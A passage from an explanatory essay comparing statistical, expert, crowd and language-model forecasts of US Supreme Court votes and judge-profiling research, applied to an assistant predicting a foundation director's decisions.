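The best-known test of such trees took place in October Term 2002. In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004), Ruger, Kim and colleagues collected forecasts for every argued case of the term, before oral argument, from a statistical model and a panel of legal specialists.

The same team gives the details in a shorter account, Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*. The trees were trained on all 628 cases that the nine sitting justices had decided together. For each case they used six facts:

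- the regional appeals court it came from
- its subject
- the type of party bringing the appeal, such as an employer or an injured person
- the type of party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the party appealing argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

Two trees checked whether the case looked like a unanimous liberal or a unanimous conservative decision. If they gave no clear answer, nine more trees each forecast one justice's vote. Some of these used the forecast for one justice to help predict another's vote.

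The first question in the tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor was whether the lower court's ruling was liberal. If it was, the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse. That term the Court heard two challenges to the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan, one against the law school (*Grutter v. Bollinger*) and one against the undergraduate college (*Gratz v. Bollinger*). All six facts were the same in both cases, so the tree predicted reversal in both. O'Connor voted to uphold the law school's policy and strike down the college's. She voted differently because the two policies worked differently, and none of the six facts covered how a policy worked.

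The 83 specialists could take such differences into account. They were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of the 83 had clerked for a justice. Each forecast only cases in his or her own field and could read whatever he or she liked. Large majorities thought that three of the model's six facts, the court of origin and the identities of the two parties, were unimportant.

| Forecaster, October Term 2002 | Votes correct | Case outcomes correct |
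|---|---|---|
| Classification trees | 400 of 600 (66.7%) | 51 of 68 (75.0%) |
| Experts, counted individually | 1,015 of 1,494 (67.9%) | 101 of 171 (59.1%) |

The experts do better when their forecasts are combined by majority vote. The majority was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21, which is 66% correct if the seven ties are excluded. The trees are still ahead, but with only 68 cases the lead could be luck. Martin and colleagues also had to correct the forecasts they had posted online, because a programming error had made them differ from what the trees implied. They give no score for always predicting reversal, which would have been an obvious baseline.

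### Equal on votes, ahead on outcomes

Two forecasters can be equally good at predicting votes even when one is much better at predicting winners. Suppose the Court reverses a decision by five votes to four, and two forecasters each get six of the nine votes right. The first gets one of the five reversers and two of the four dissenters wrong, and so predicts a six-to-three reversal and has the right winner. The second gets two reversers and one dissenter wrong, and so predicts that the Court will affirm by five to four and has the wrong winner.

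Feldman's warning about errors on the justices in the middle applies here. In 2002 the experts were good at predicting the votes of the most liberal and most conservative justices and worst at predicting those of O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote. The trees did much better than the experts on O'Connor, Justice Anthony Kennedy and Chief Justice William Rehnquist.

That can't be the whole explanation. The experts picked the wrong winner in 34.7% of the term's unanimous decisions, where no single justice was decisive (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2011, *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*).

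The experts did beat the trees in one area, cases about the powers and procedures of the courts. *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete* asked whether the wording of a statute prevented a defendant from moving a lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm nine to zero, while the trees predicted a five-to-four reversal. The experts had read the statute's wording, and questions like this tend to depend on a few words of text.

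An agent with a single principal should pay attention to the vote figures. On a court of nine, a wrong forecast about one justice often doesn't change the result, and two wrong forecasts can cancel out. The foundation director decides alone, so whenever the agent forecasts her decision wrongly, it makes the wrong decision.

### A much longer record

The 2002 trees worked only for one set of nine justices. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) wanted a method that would keep working as the Court's membership changed, so in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* they tested theirs on decisions from 1816 to 2015.

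Katz and colleagues used a random forest, a large collection of classification trees. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the past votes and considers only some of the available facts at each step, so the trees make different mistakes, and averaging their predictions cancels out some of those mistakes. To forecast a term, they used only votes from earlier terms. After each term, they added its votes to the record and grew five more trees. When the Court's membership changed, they started a new forest.

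The facts came from the Supreme Court Database and included the parties, the issue, the court below and the justices' stated reason for taking the case. Katz and colleagues added summaries of each justice's past behaviour, such as how often she voted to reverse, how often she dissented, and how liberal or conservative her votes were on average. They also measured how far the lower court's ruling was from that average. The inputs therefore included something close to an ideology score.

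The forest predicted 71.9% of votes and 70.2% of case outcomes correctly. For most of the Court's history the justices affirmed more often than they reversed, so always predicting reversal would be a weak baseline. Katz and colleagues used a stronger one, which predicts whichever result was most common in the previous ten terms. It gets 66.2% of votes and 67.5% of outcomes right. By the measure used for the foundation's assistant, the forest makes 17% fewer errors than this baseline on votes and 8% fewer on outcomes. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forest, because the researchers chose the ten-term window after seeing which length worked best.

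The forest lost much of its advantage over the simple rules under John Roberts, who became Chief Justice in 2005. Stiglitz later trained it on about 80,000 votes cast since 1946 and tested it on October Term 2024, where it got 68% of votes right. His adaptation of the 2002 method, trained only on cases since 2010, also got 68%. When he cut the training cases to the two terms in which the current nine justices had sat together, accuracy fell to 66%. The extra decades seem to have added little, but two terms were too few. An assistant working for a new director would similarly have to choose whether to learn from her predecessor's decisions.

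### When the other votes are known

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo got 83% of votes right, a much higher score than any of these methods, but on a different task. They predicted each justice's vote from the votes of the other eight justices in the same case and the Court's earlier voting record, ignoring what the case was about. Their method sorts justices into groups that tend to vote alike and cases into groups that tend to divide the Court in the same way. It considers many possible groupings and gives more weight to those that fit the record well.

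Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the other eight votes become known at the same time as the ninth. Those eight votes are also strong evidence about the ninth. In a unanimous case, for example, the other eight all agree, so the ninth is easy to guess. Predicting that each judge will side with the majority of the other eight gets 71% of votes right.

The comparison is more revealing in five-to-four decisions, where the majority rule does badly. If the missing vote belongs to one of the four dissenters, the other eight are split five to three against her, so the rule is always wrong. If it belongs to one of the five in the majority, the others are split four to four, and the prediction is a random guess. On average the rule gets 2.5 of the nine votes right, or 28%, while Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's method got 77%.

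The justices vote in stable groups, and the groups are strongest when the Court is closely divided. But the Court divides in more than one way. The most common group of five accounted for less than half of the five-to-four decisions, so placing the justices on a single left-to-right scale would miss many of the patterns the method found.

An assistant could use such a method if the foundation had nine trustees and eight had already voted. The method doesn't help predict how the trustees will respond to a request that none of them has seen.

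### A language model trained on the justices' votes

Coded facts such as "employer" or "civil rights" leave out nearly everything the lawyers argue about. Stiglitz tried to include some of it. For each case since 2010, he collected the lower court's decision, the written arguments from the parties and outside groups, and the transcript of oral argument. He used large language models to extract the main features, including the legal questions and the likely effects of deciding them either way. From the transcripts, he extracted how often each justice questioned each side, how hostile the questions were, and who interrupted whom.

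Stiglitz then trained another language model to predict votes from these features. He used Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released for others to download and adapt. Each training example covered one justice in one case, and training adjusted the model to give higher probabilities to the votes the justices had actually cast. He then tested it on the held-out 2024 term.

The model gives each justice a probability of voting to reverse. To forecast the winner, Stiglitz simulated the nine votes 10,000 times and counted how often at least five were for reversal. The simulation has to account for the correlation between justices' votes. If each of the nine has a 0.6 chance of voting to reverse, the Court reverses with probability 0.73 when they vote independently, but only 0.6 when they always vote the same way.

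It had to beat the players of FantasySCOTUS, an online league for predicting the Court's decisions. Josh Blackman, the law professor who launched the league in 2009, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that the best players predicted up to 85% of cases. In any large league somebody will have a lucky year, so the players' combined forecast is a better guide to human ability than the winner's score.

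| Forecaster, October Term 2024 | Votes correct | Outcomes correct | Share of baseline vote errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 65% | 73% | 0% |
| 2002 method, adapted | 68% | 72% | 9% |
| Katz and colleagues' forest, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% | 9% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% | 26% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% | 46% |

The older methods barely beat the baseline on votes and don't beat it on outcomes. Stiglitz's model removes (0.74 − 0.65) / 0.35, or 26%, of the baseline's errors on votes, and the crowd removes 46%. The crowd had the advantage that its members could read commentary, follow the political news and change their forecasts until just before the decision, while the model's forecasts were fixed at the end of oral argument.

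The ranking is the opposite for case outcomes, but the numbers are small. The Court reversed in 41 of the 56 cases, so always predicting reversal gets 41 right. Stiglitz's model got 46. It predicted that the Court would affirm in only nine cases, and it was right in seven of them. If those nine forecasts had been coin tosses, seven or more would have been right about 9% of the time. The model's lead over the crowd is even smaller, at about three cases. The advantage on votes is more secure because it rests on 501 votes, though votes in the same case are not independent.

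The model's probabilities are also useful. Its Brier score on votes is 0.17. Giving every vote the same 0.655 chance of reversal, the actual frequency that term, would score 0.655 × 0.345, or about 0.226. The model improves on this by about a quarter, roughly in line with the 26% of errors it removes. Stiglitz instead compares the model's score with the 0.35 that results from predicting reversal with complete certainty, which is easier to beat.

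### Which justices are predictable

In the strong version of the attitudinal model, the justices with the most extreme views should be the easiest to predict, because they would want the same side to win in almost every case. Stiglitz found this was true of the liberals. His model correctly predicted 86% of the votes of Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. But it predicted only 70% for Clarence Thomas and 67% for Samuel Alito, the two most conservative justices by Martin–Quinn score. It did better on Roberts and Kavanaugh, who are closer to the middle.

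Stiglitz offers *Thompson v. United States* as an example. A man had been convicted of making false statements to a bank regulator, and the Court held that the law covers false statements but not misleading statements that are true. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, perhaps because they seldom side with criminal defendants. Both voted to reverse. Stiglitz suggests that their commitment to the wording of statutes outweighed their usual scepticism about defendants.

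The liberals may also be easier to predict because they are outnumbered. The six conservatives have more influence over which cases the Court takes, and many of the difficult cases divide the conservatives. In *NRC v. Texas*, a dispute about a federal agency's power, Kavanaugh wrote for a majority that rejected the challenge on procedural grounds, while Alito and Thomas would have decided the dispute on its merits and ruled against the agency.

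These accuracy figures need the same correction as the others, because the justices do not all vote to reverse equally often. Stiglitz reports enough about each justice to calculate how many times they voted to reverse, and so how many errors a forecaster would make by always predicting reversal. Because he rounds his figures, a few of the counts below could be off by one.

| Justice | Model's accuracy | Errors if always predicting reversal | Model's errors |
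|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86% | 18 | 8 |
| Jackson | 86% | 16 | 8 |
| Roberts | 77% | 15 | 13 |
| Kavanaugh | 74% | 15 | 15 |
| Kagan | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| Gorsuch | 70% | 24 | 16 |
| Barrett | 70% | 19 | 17 |
| Thomas | 70% | 23 | 17 |
| Alito | 67% | 24 | 18 |

The model predicted Kavanaugh's votes with 74% accuracy, but he votes to reverse about that often, so guessing "reverse" every time would do about as well. For Alito and Thomas, who reverse less often, the model made about a quarter fewer errors than that guess would. It improved on the guess least for Kavanaugh, Barrett and Roberts, which is closer to what the attitudinal model would predict and resembles the experts' trouble with O'Connor in 2002.

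The results still count against a purely ideological account. If ideology settled nearly every vote, the model should have done about as well on Alito and Thomas as on Sotomayor, for whom it removed more than half of the baseline's errors. The evidence is modest, though, because each justice cast fewer than sixty votes. Stiglitz finds that the model's accuracy for Sotomayor differs from its accuracy for Alito by more than chance would easily explain, but does not clearly differ from its accuracy for Kagan.

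### What the justices reveal at oral argument

The oral argument transcripts are the only part of Stiglitz's material that shows the justices reacting to the new case, a few weeks or months before they announce the decision. The written arguments describe the case, and the voting record describes the justices' past behaviour.

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether oral argument helps in forecasting votes. Chief Justice Roberts published a small study soon after he joined the Court, in which the side that got more questions lost 86% of 28 cases. But a forecaster might have known from the case file that those sides were likely to lose. Measuring what oral argument adds requires comparing forecasts made with and without the transcripts, keeping all other information the same.

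Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, predicted case outcomes from 2005 to 2015. Boosting builds classification trees in sequence, and each new tree gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. Using only facts from the Supreme Court Database, their method was right 60.6% of the time, well below the 68% achieved by always predicting a win for the party that appealed. Using only information from oral argument, it was right 72.5% of the time, and using both, 74.0%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kaufman and colleagues shuffled their cases before dividing them into training and test groups. But the shuffling helped all three versions, so it probably doesn't explain the large gap between the version without oral argument and the two with it.

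Stiglitz retrained his model without the transcripts and tested it on the same 2024 cases. Accuracy fell from 74% to 70% on votes and from 82% to 71% on outcomes, slightly below what always predicting reversal would achieve. Without the justices' questions, the model mostly predicted reversal, and it correctly predicted only three of the Court's 15 affirmances.

The transcripts raised accuracy by ten percentage points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, and by a little for Roberts and Kagan. For Kavanaugh, Barrett, Thomas and Alito, they made almost no difference or slightly lowered it. Stiglitz thinks Sotomayor and Jackson may show their opinions more openly. Gorsuch's views may instead be too complicated for the model to work out from the file, since without the transcripts it got only about 55% of his votes right, no better than always predicting reversal.

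Justices' questions at oral argument can also mislead. Feldman notes that after the argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, a 2026 case about police use of phone-location records, the Associated Press thought the Court would side with the police. The Court then ruled six to three that obtaining the records was a search under the Constitution.

For an AI agent, the version without transcripts is often more relevant. If the foundation director has already written "who else is funding this?" in the margin of an application, the assistant has a clue like those at oral argument. But if it must handle the request before she sees it, it has only the application and her past decisions. On the Court, using that kind of information raised accuracy on votes from the baseline's 65% to 70%, which eliminated about 14% of the baseline's errors (0.05 / 0.35).

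### Whether the models had already seen the answers

Stiglitz's model was built on Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024, before the 2024 term began, so it could not have been trained on the decisions he used to test it. A possible weak point is that he used other models, which he calls frontier models but does not name, to extract the features of each case. If any of them had been trained on news from 2025, its description of what was at stake in a case might have been influenced by information about who won. This may not have happened, and it can't affect the live forecasts for the 2025 term that Stiglitz has been posting on a public website.

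The same concern applies more strongly to *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (2026), by Amit Haim and colleagues, which used several existing language models, without further training, to forecast the 2023 term. According to Stiglitz, the models predicted between 76% and 82% of case outcomes correctly, slightly worse than the human crowd that year. This would put them level with his specially trained model. But the Court finished the 2023 term in the summer of 2024, so any model trained on later text could have had the results in its training data. The figures are reliable only to the extent that the study guarded against this.

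*The Economist* published some forecasts in advance from SCOTUSbot, a forecaster it built that puts questions about prominent cases to language models. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited the public to compete with it. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* reported SCOTUSbot's prediction that the president would lose the birthright-citizenship case eight to one. He did lose, but the justices disagreed more than predicted. Harvard Law School's *Evaluating Supreme Court's 2025-26 term* counts three dissenting votes, along with a separate opinion by Kavanaugh that took a narrower view than the majority. There seems to be no public tally of SCOTUSbot's forecasts for the whole term.

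Lawyers writing in The National Law Review tried something similar with *Chatrie*. After oral argument, while the case was still pending, they gave the case materials to three commercial legal tools, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé. All three predicted that the Court would reverse the ruling against Chatrie, two of them by five to four and one by seven to two. These predictions were better than the Associated Press's reading of the case, and the tools could not have had access to the outcome, but this is only one case.

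Prominent cases are a poor sample for testing a forecaster because they leave out most technical cases about statutes. Kirill Muzyka, who won the FantasySCOTUS league for the 2024 term, told The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that he finds these technical cases harder to predict than famous constitutional ones. He thinks the justices often come to them without firm views and use oral argument to explore the question.

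### How much the record adds to an ideology score

None of these studies measures how much a justice's case history improves predictions of her votes beyond what her ideology score provides, though each comes close in a different way.

The 2002 trees and the random forest both used information about ideology, though it wasn't labeled as a score. The trees included the direction of the lower court's ruling for every justice except John Paul Stevens, who was predicted to vote liberal in nearly every case. In effect, fitting the trees to the record identified which justices disliked liberal rulings. Katz and colleagues included each justice's average voting direction as an input to their forest. When these methods succeed, we can't tell how much of that success an ideology score alone would have achieved. Stillwell and Harrington raised the same doubt about language models.

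Feldman's study of the 2025 term has the right structure because it tests several forecasters on the same 56 decisions and 495 votes. The forecasters include Martin–Quinn ideology scores, measures of the questioning at oral argument, the two combined, and simple rules such as always picking the party that appealed. But the study compares ideology with oral argument and doesn't test a forecaster trained on each justice's past cases.

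For the 2024 term, always predicting reversal gets 65% of votes right. The forest, which uses each justice's political leaning and some coarse facts about the case, gets 68%. Stiglitz's model without oral argument, which uses a much fuller description of each case, gets 70%. As a rough estimate, then, the richer record adds about two percentage points, or ten votes out of 501. The true gain could be larger or smaller, because the two models differ in their training cases and methods as well as in their information about each justice.

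A difference of two percentage points is also hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose two equally good forecasters disagree about 15% of a term's 500 votes. Chance alone will typically put one of them ahead by about 1.7 points, or by more if justices' votes in the same case are correlated. With ten terms of votes, the typical gap would shrink to about half a point.

A proper comparison would use the same learning method for three versions of a model and forecast ten or more terms, each from earlier terms only. The first version would use only how often each justice votes to reverse. The second would add the justice's ideology score, estimated from votes before the test term, and the facts of the new case. The third would add her votes in earlier cases, with the facts of each. Including the new case's facts in the second version ensures that any improvement they bring isn't attributed to her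 voting record. The improvement from the second version to the third would then measure how much her record adds to her ideology score. Researchers should report this improvement separately for cases in which justices with similar scores disagreed, because if the score places her correctly among her colleagues, her record can improve the forecast only in those cases.

A useful check is to replace Sotomayor's past votes in the last version with those of Jackson, whose score is close to hers, and then forecast Sotomayor's votes again. If the forecasts are just as accurate, they rely on how liberal justices vote in general and not on anything particular to Sotomayor. Less accurate forecasts would mean that Sotomayor's record contains something about her that the score leaves out.

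The foundation could do the same with its 200 decisions. In the invented example, the label "cautious" predicted 75% of decisions correctly and the tree predicted 81%, but the six extra points came from a rule about deadlines that many directors might follow. The foundation could test whether the assistant has learned anything about this director by training it on another cautious director's decisions and checking whether it forecasts her next fifty decisions less accurately than when trained on her own.

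## Building a profile from written reasons

Two cautious directors can refuse the same request for different reasons. Suppose a theatre company asks the foundation for three years of funding in advance to tour villages. The director refuses and writes in the file that she couldn't check on progress until the money was gone. The director of a neighbouring foundation refuses the same request, writing that the arts should wait until every village has a doctor. A month later the company asks both of them for one year's funding in quarterly instalments. She will probably approve it, and he will refuse again. Because their first decisions on the theatre were identical, an assistant could have predicted this disagreement only from their written reasons.

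Such differences don't show in the Court's votes either. Counting Alito's and Thomas's votes in criminal cases would not reveal the commitment to statutory wording that Stiglitz used to explain their votes in *Thompson v. United States*, but their opinions discuss it at length. For much the same reason, lawyers read a judge's old opinions before arguing in front of her.

### Fourteen questions about an opinion

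*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* turns this habit into a test called LePhilBench. The researchers collected 489 cases from December 2005 to June 2025, each with exactly one opinion of the Court and one dissent. For the test set, they chose the five latest majority opinions and five latest dissents by each of the eleven justices who had written the most. This gave them 110 cases and 220 opinions, since each case has a majority opinion and a dissent.

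A law professor helped design fourteen questions about a judge's legal outlook. Each has two opposing answers and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". The questions include whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose, whether the Constitution's meaning is fixed, how far courts should defer to the government, and how firmly precedent should bind. Three annotators with training in legal theory answered all fourteen questions for every opinion, each spending more than an hour per case.

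Any two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, since there are only three options. Fleiss' kappa corrects for luck in the same way that the share of errors removed corrects accuracy for the base rate:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if they picked answers at random, in the proportions that all three annotators used overall. The kappa of 0.474 implies a chance agreement of about 41%, since (0.691 − 0.412) / (1 − 0.412) = 0.474. Trained readers therefore got a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

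They agreed most often, 76% to 81% of the time, on five questions about legal method and the role of courts, including whether to favor a law's text or its purpose. They agreed only 53% of the time on the most political question, a choice between limited government with traditional values and active government with progressive change. They agreed least, 51% of the time, on whether the law should treat everyone the same or correct for disadvantage.

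Ten language models from five companies then answered the same questions. On the five easiest, they agreed with individual annotators 75% to 79% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another. The same questions were hard for the models and the humans, and the models chose "hard to say" more often when the humans were split. A model can apparently do this reading about as consistently as a law student. But law students disagree half the time on the hardest questions, so a profile's scores on those questions are unreliable whether a person or a model does the reading.

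### From labels to a forecast

To build a justice's profile, a model labels each of her earlier opinions −1 for the first answer to a question, +1 for the second and 0 for "hard to say". Her score on that question is the average of the nonzero labels. If six opinions favour text, two favour purpose and three give no clear answer, her score is (−6 + 2) / 8 = −0.5. The score doesn't show how many opinions it is based on, so −0.5 could come from eight opinions or eighty. A score of zero could mean that she is evenly divided or that she has never addressed the question.

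The model then receives the facts of a new case, a yes-or-no legal question and the justice's fourteen scores, and must answer as she would. It doesn't receive her name or whether she was in the majority. The majority and the dissent always give opposite answers, so each case supplies two tests, one for each opinion's author. Without a profile, the two prompts are identical. A model that gives the same answer to both gets one right and one wrong, so its overall accuracy is 50%.

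| Forecaster | Court opinions correct | Dissents correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models, no profile | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of ten models, with profile | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (best overall), with profile | 89.1% | 53.3% | 71.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (best on dissents), with profile | 80.0% | 57.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (weakest), with profile | 82.7% | 20.3% | 51.5% |

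On average, the profile raised accuracy on dissents by 31.4 points and lowered it on Court opinions by 7.9. The overall gain was 11.7 points, half the difference between the two. If the profile had only made the models change answers at random, the gain on dissents would have matched the loss on Court opinions. The gain was larger, so the profiles contained information that the models could use.

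We can estimate roughly how often the models used the profiles well. The two justices in each case disagreed, so a model either gets both right, gets both wrong, or gives them the same answer and gets one right. An overall accuracy of 61.7% means that the share of cases with both right exceeded the share with both wrong by 23 percentage points. The average model therefore got both justices right in at least 23% of cases, and in at most 41%, because it got only 41% of dissents right. In at least 42% of cases, it gave both justices the same answer despite their different profiles.

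These figures aren't comparable with the 74% of votes that Stiglitz's model predicted, because LePhilBench contains only divided cases and its baseline is 50%, not 65%.

### Could the models have remembered the cases?

Without a profile, the models' answers matched the Court's in 90.9% of cases. Always choosing the more common answer would have matched it in 57%. The researchers conclude that the models were mostly recalling decisions, and this is surely right. Even with the help of oral argument, Stiglitz's model correctly predicted only 82% of outcomes in a term that could not have been in its training data. The latest decision in LePhilBench dates from June 2025 and the models date from 2026, so their training text could easily have included every opinion in the test.

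Withholding the justice's name doesn't solve this problem. A model might recognize a case from its facts and recall that the liberal justices dissented. If the profile then favours active government and purpose over text, the model can infer that the justice is a liberal and give the dissent's answer. It would get both justices right by using the profile only to identify their party, without reasoning about how someone with that outlook would approach the legal question.

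The researchers tested how much the profile depends on the most openly political of its fourteen questions. Without that question, the profile still raised accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 11.9 for the full profile built in the same way. Thirteen of the fourteen questions improved accuracy when used alone. Surprisingly, the exception was whether to follow precedent. Removing the most political question does not rid the profile of politics, however. On the present Court, attachment to text and to a fixed constitutional meaning is more common among conservatives, and the researchers acknowledge that legal philosophy and political ideology are hard to separate.

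*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* outlines two further tests that would help settle the matter. One is to use unfamiliar cases, ideally those the Court decides after a model's training text ends. If the profile still added about 12 points on those cases, memory could not explain the gain. Collecting enough cases would take time, since a term like the one that began in October 2024 has only about 34 divided cases.

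The other test is to alter the profile. Researchers could take a justice who favours text, change that score to favour purpose and leave the other thirteen alone. The model's answer should then change often in disputes over the wording of a statute and rarely in disputes that don't involve wording. A model that treats the profile only as a sign of party would respond to the change in both kinds of case or in neither. Researchers could also run a simpler comparison, replacing the fourteen scores with a single ideology score and measuring how much of the gain remained, especially in cases where Kavanaugh and Gorsuch vote on opposite sides.

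### Old reasons and recent ones

Because justices' views change over time, LePhilBench also compares four ways of combining a justice's past opinions. The first is a plain average. The second gives an opinion that is *t* years old a weight of 2^(−*t*/5), so its influence halves every five years. The third assumes, as Martin and Quinn did, that her position moves by small random steps, and estimates her current position. The fourth uses only her latest opinion on each question. LePhilBench tests all four on the opinions each justice wrote, then adds the opinions she joined in full without writing or joining anything else in the case.

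| How the profile combines past opinions | Gain in accuracy, own opinions only | Gain with joined opinions added |
|---|---|---|
| Recent opinions weigh more | 11.9 points | 12.7 points |
| Plain average | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| Random steps | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Latest opinion only | 8.8 | 8.6 |

The first two rows differ by about as much as repeated runs of the same method, so they don't show which method is better. The effect of relying on the latest opinion alone is clearer, as it did about three points worse. One opinion may reflect an unusual case or the wishes of colleagues whose votes the author needed. Similarly, Stiglitz found that limiting the training cases to the two most recent terms made forecasts slightly worse. Including opinions a justice had joined helped a little in three of the four methods, so joining someone else's opinion seems to be weak evidence of her own reasoning.

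The choice of weighting can matter a good deal when the record is short. Suppose the director wrote notes two years ago and one year ago that favoured established charities, and a note this week that favours an untested one. If the first two score −1 and the third +1, the plain average is −0.33, which suggests that she prefers established charities. If weights halve every year, the three notes count for 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the score is (−0.25 − 0.5 + 1) / 1.75, or 0.14, a slight preference for untested ones. Using only the latest note gives +1 and ignores her earlier preference. Five years may be a sensible half-life for justices who serve for decades, but it would be far too long for a director whose priorities change with each annual budget.

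With written reasons, an assistant can also discount only what has gone out of date, instead of discounting everything by age. When the foundation's investments lost a fifth of their value, the director's earlier notes saying "we can afford to commit for three years" went out of date, but her notes saying that all applicants should face the same deadline still applied. An assistant that had only dates and decisions would have to discount the decisions behind both sets of notes equally, or not at all.

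### Sounding like the judge

Fourteen scores leave out most of what several hundred pages contain, and other researchers have trained models on the pages themselves. In an early attempt, *Blind Judgement*, Hamilton (2023) used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Hamilton trained a base model on the Court's unanimous decisions, then made nine versions, each trained further on one justice's opinions. Given a short description of a case, each version produced an opinion and a vote.

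The nine models together predicted 60% of 96 test cases correctly, compared with 54% for a single model trained on majority opinions. Accuracy for individual justices ranged from 65% for Alito to 50% for Antonin Scalia. The opinions they generated cited precedents that did not exist. Because the models predicted votes better than chance while citing invented law, Hamilton suggested that the Court's decisions may not always rest on coherent legal reasons. A simpler explanation is that the models learned which subjects went with which votes, and the legal arguments they generated had no bearing on the predictions.

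Current models imitate much better. In *JudgeMeNot*, Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026) trained models of individual judges who write in Hebrew, first on the text of each judge's decisions, then on instructions and answers generated from those decisions. Their method beat other personalization methods on similarity of wording, style and meaning, and its output was indistinguishable from human judges' reasoning. Such imitation could help the director draft letters, but it is weaker evidence about what she would decide, because a refusal and an approval can share a style and most of their sentences.

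Simulated oral arguments show how far apart realism and fidelity can be. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, had models continue real Supreme Court arguments from 2024 by writing a named justice's next remark. Human raters compared the results with each other and with what the justice had really said. Counting ties as half a win, the best simulator won 56% of its comparisons and the real justices won 41%. (Some real remarks were about procedure, which may have put the justices at a disadvantage.)

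The researchers then altered some transcripts so that the lawyer abandoned the client's case and argued for the other side. A real justice would be expected to object, but the simulated ones objected less than 10% of the time. They also asked a narrower range of questions than real justices do. Adding a description of the justice's judicial philosophy and political leaning did not noticeably change how combative the questions were. Zhang and colleagues used models that are now at least a year old, and newer ones may object more readily. Still, the researchers would not have found the problem from the raters' preferences alone, and a foundation director might similarly be impressed by an assistant that wrote in her voice but let a bad application through.

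### Checking that the profile does something

If a profile captures one particular judge, it should work less well for others. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tested this on child-custody rulings by French appeal courts. French law lists factors for judges to consider when deciding where a child will live but doesn't rank them, which leaves plenty of room for individual judgement. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of thirteen judges, using 308 to 824 rulings per judge, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges.

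The individual models did better, with an F1 of up to 0.93 compared with 0.83 for the general one, and the patterns they learned did not transfer to other judges. This is encouraging for an assistant with a single principal, because a few hundred of the right person's decisions were more useful than thousands of other people's. The size of the advantage is less certain. The 0.93 is the best of thirteen results, and some judges' test sets, each a fifth of the judge's rulings, had only sixty or so. Many cases also involved siblings, whose circumstances are usually similar. If one child's ruling was in the training set and a sibling's was in the test set, the forecast would have been too easy.

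Since 2019, France has banned the reuse of judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional behaviour, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Zambrano replaced the names with seven-letter French words and kept the real identities separate from the outcomes. English law has no such ban, and *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair, 2026) used the names of judges in 13,937 employment-tribunal decisions.

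The researchers compared two ways of telling a model who the judge was. One put the judge's name in the prompt. The other gave each judge a list of numbers, which training adjusted to help predict that judge's decisions. A "gate" controlled how much the numbers counted for each type of outcome. Adding the name to an otherwise identical prompt raised the F1 score, averaged over four outcomes, from 0.57 to 0.60. The best model with learned numbers reached 0.65, though part of that improvement came from other changes in its design.

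Sójka and colleagues also devised a direct check on whether a model uses the judge's identity. They kept each case's text the same, swapped in 32 other judges, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The predictions changed about two and a half times as much for the model with learned numbers as for the one with the judge's name in its prompt. An assistant's developers could run the same check with the neighbouring director's profile before any outcomes are known, though it would show only whether the profile affects the forecasts, not whether it improves them.

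The tribunal study also illustrates a risk for anyone who builds a record. It took its descriptions of the facts from the final judgments, because the original filings were not available at scale. A judge who has decided to dismiss a claim may unintentionally describe the facts in a way that makes dismissal look natural. A model can then predict the result from the slant of the description, and it will do worse on a new case whose description lacks that slant.

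### What to keep beside each decision

Reasons seem to be worth storing even when they are brief and informal. In *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 trained annotators to choose between pairs of AI responses or declare themselves neutral, then to watch a replay and explain each choice aloud. Language models then predicted each annotator's other choices from up to eight examples. When the examples contained only choices, the models correctly predicted judgments of helpfulness 50.1% of the time. Adding the spoken reasons raised accuracy to 53.7%, while adding a log of clicks and reading times lowered it to 49.2%. The pattern was the same for judgments of harmlessness.

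The improvement was small, and the models still did no better than always guessing the annotator's most common answer. Reasons also took about five times as long to collect as the click logs. The director won't write reasons for 200 decisions when they take that long, but she might write one line whenever her decision differs from the assistant's forecast, since those are the decisions its profile of her doesn't explain.

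A model could also draft the missing reasons. *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* (2025) reports that descriptions of a person that included model-written reasons performed competitively with those that included human-written ones. If such drafts improve forecasts, the assistant can use them, but it should label them as its own so that it doesn't later cite its guess about the director as something she said.

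Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, argue that personalization should consider when, why and for whom a response is better, as well as which one is. Applied to the rural clinic that missed the deadline, that suggests an entry like this:

| What to store | Entry for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Facts available before the decision | Application arrived two days late; no explanation in the file |
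| Decision and date | Refused, late on a Friday |
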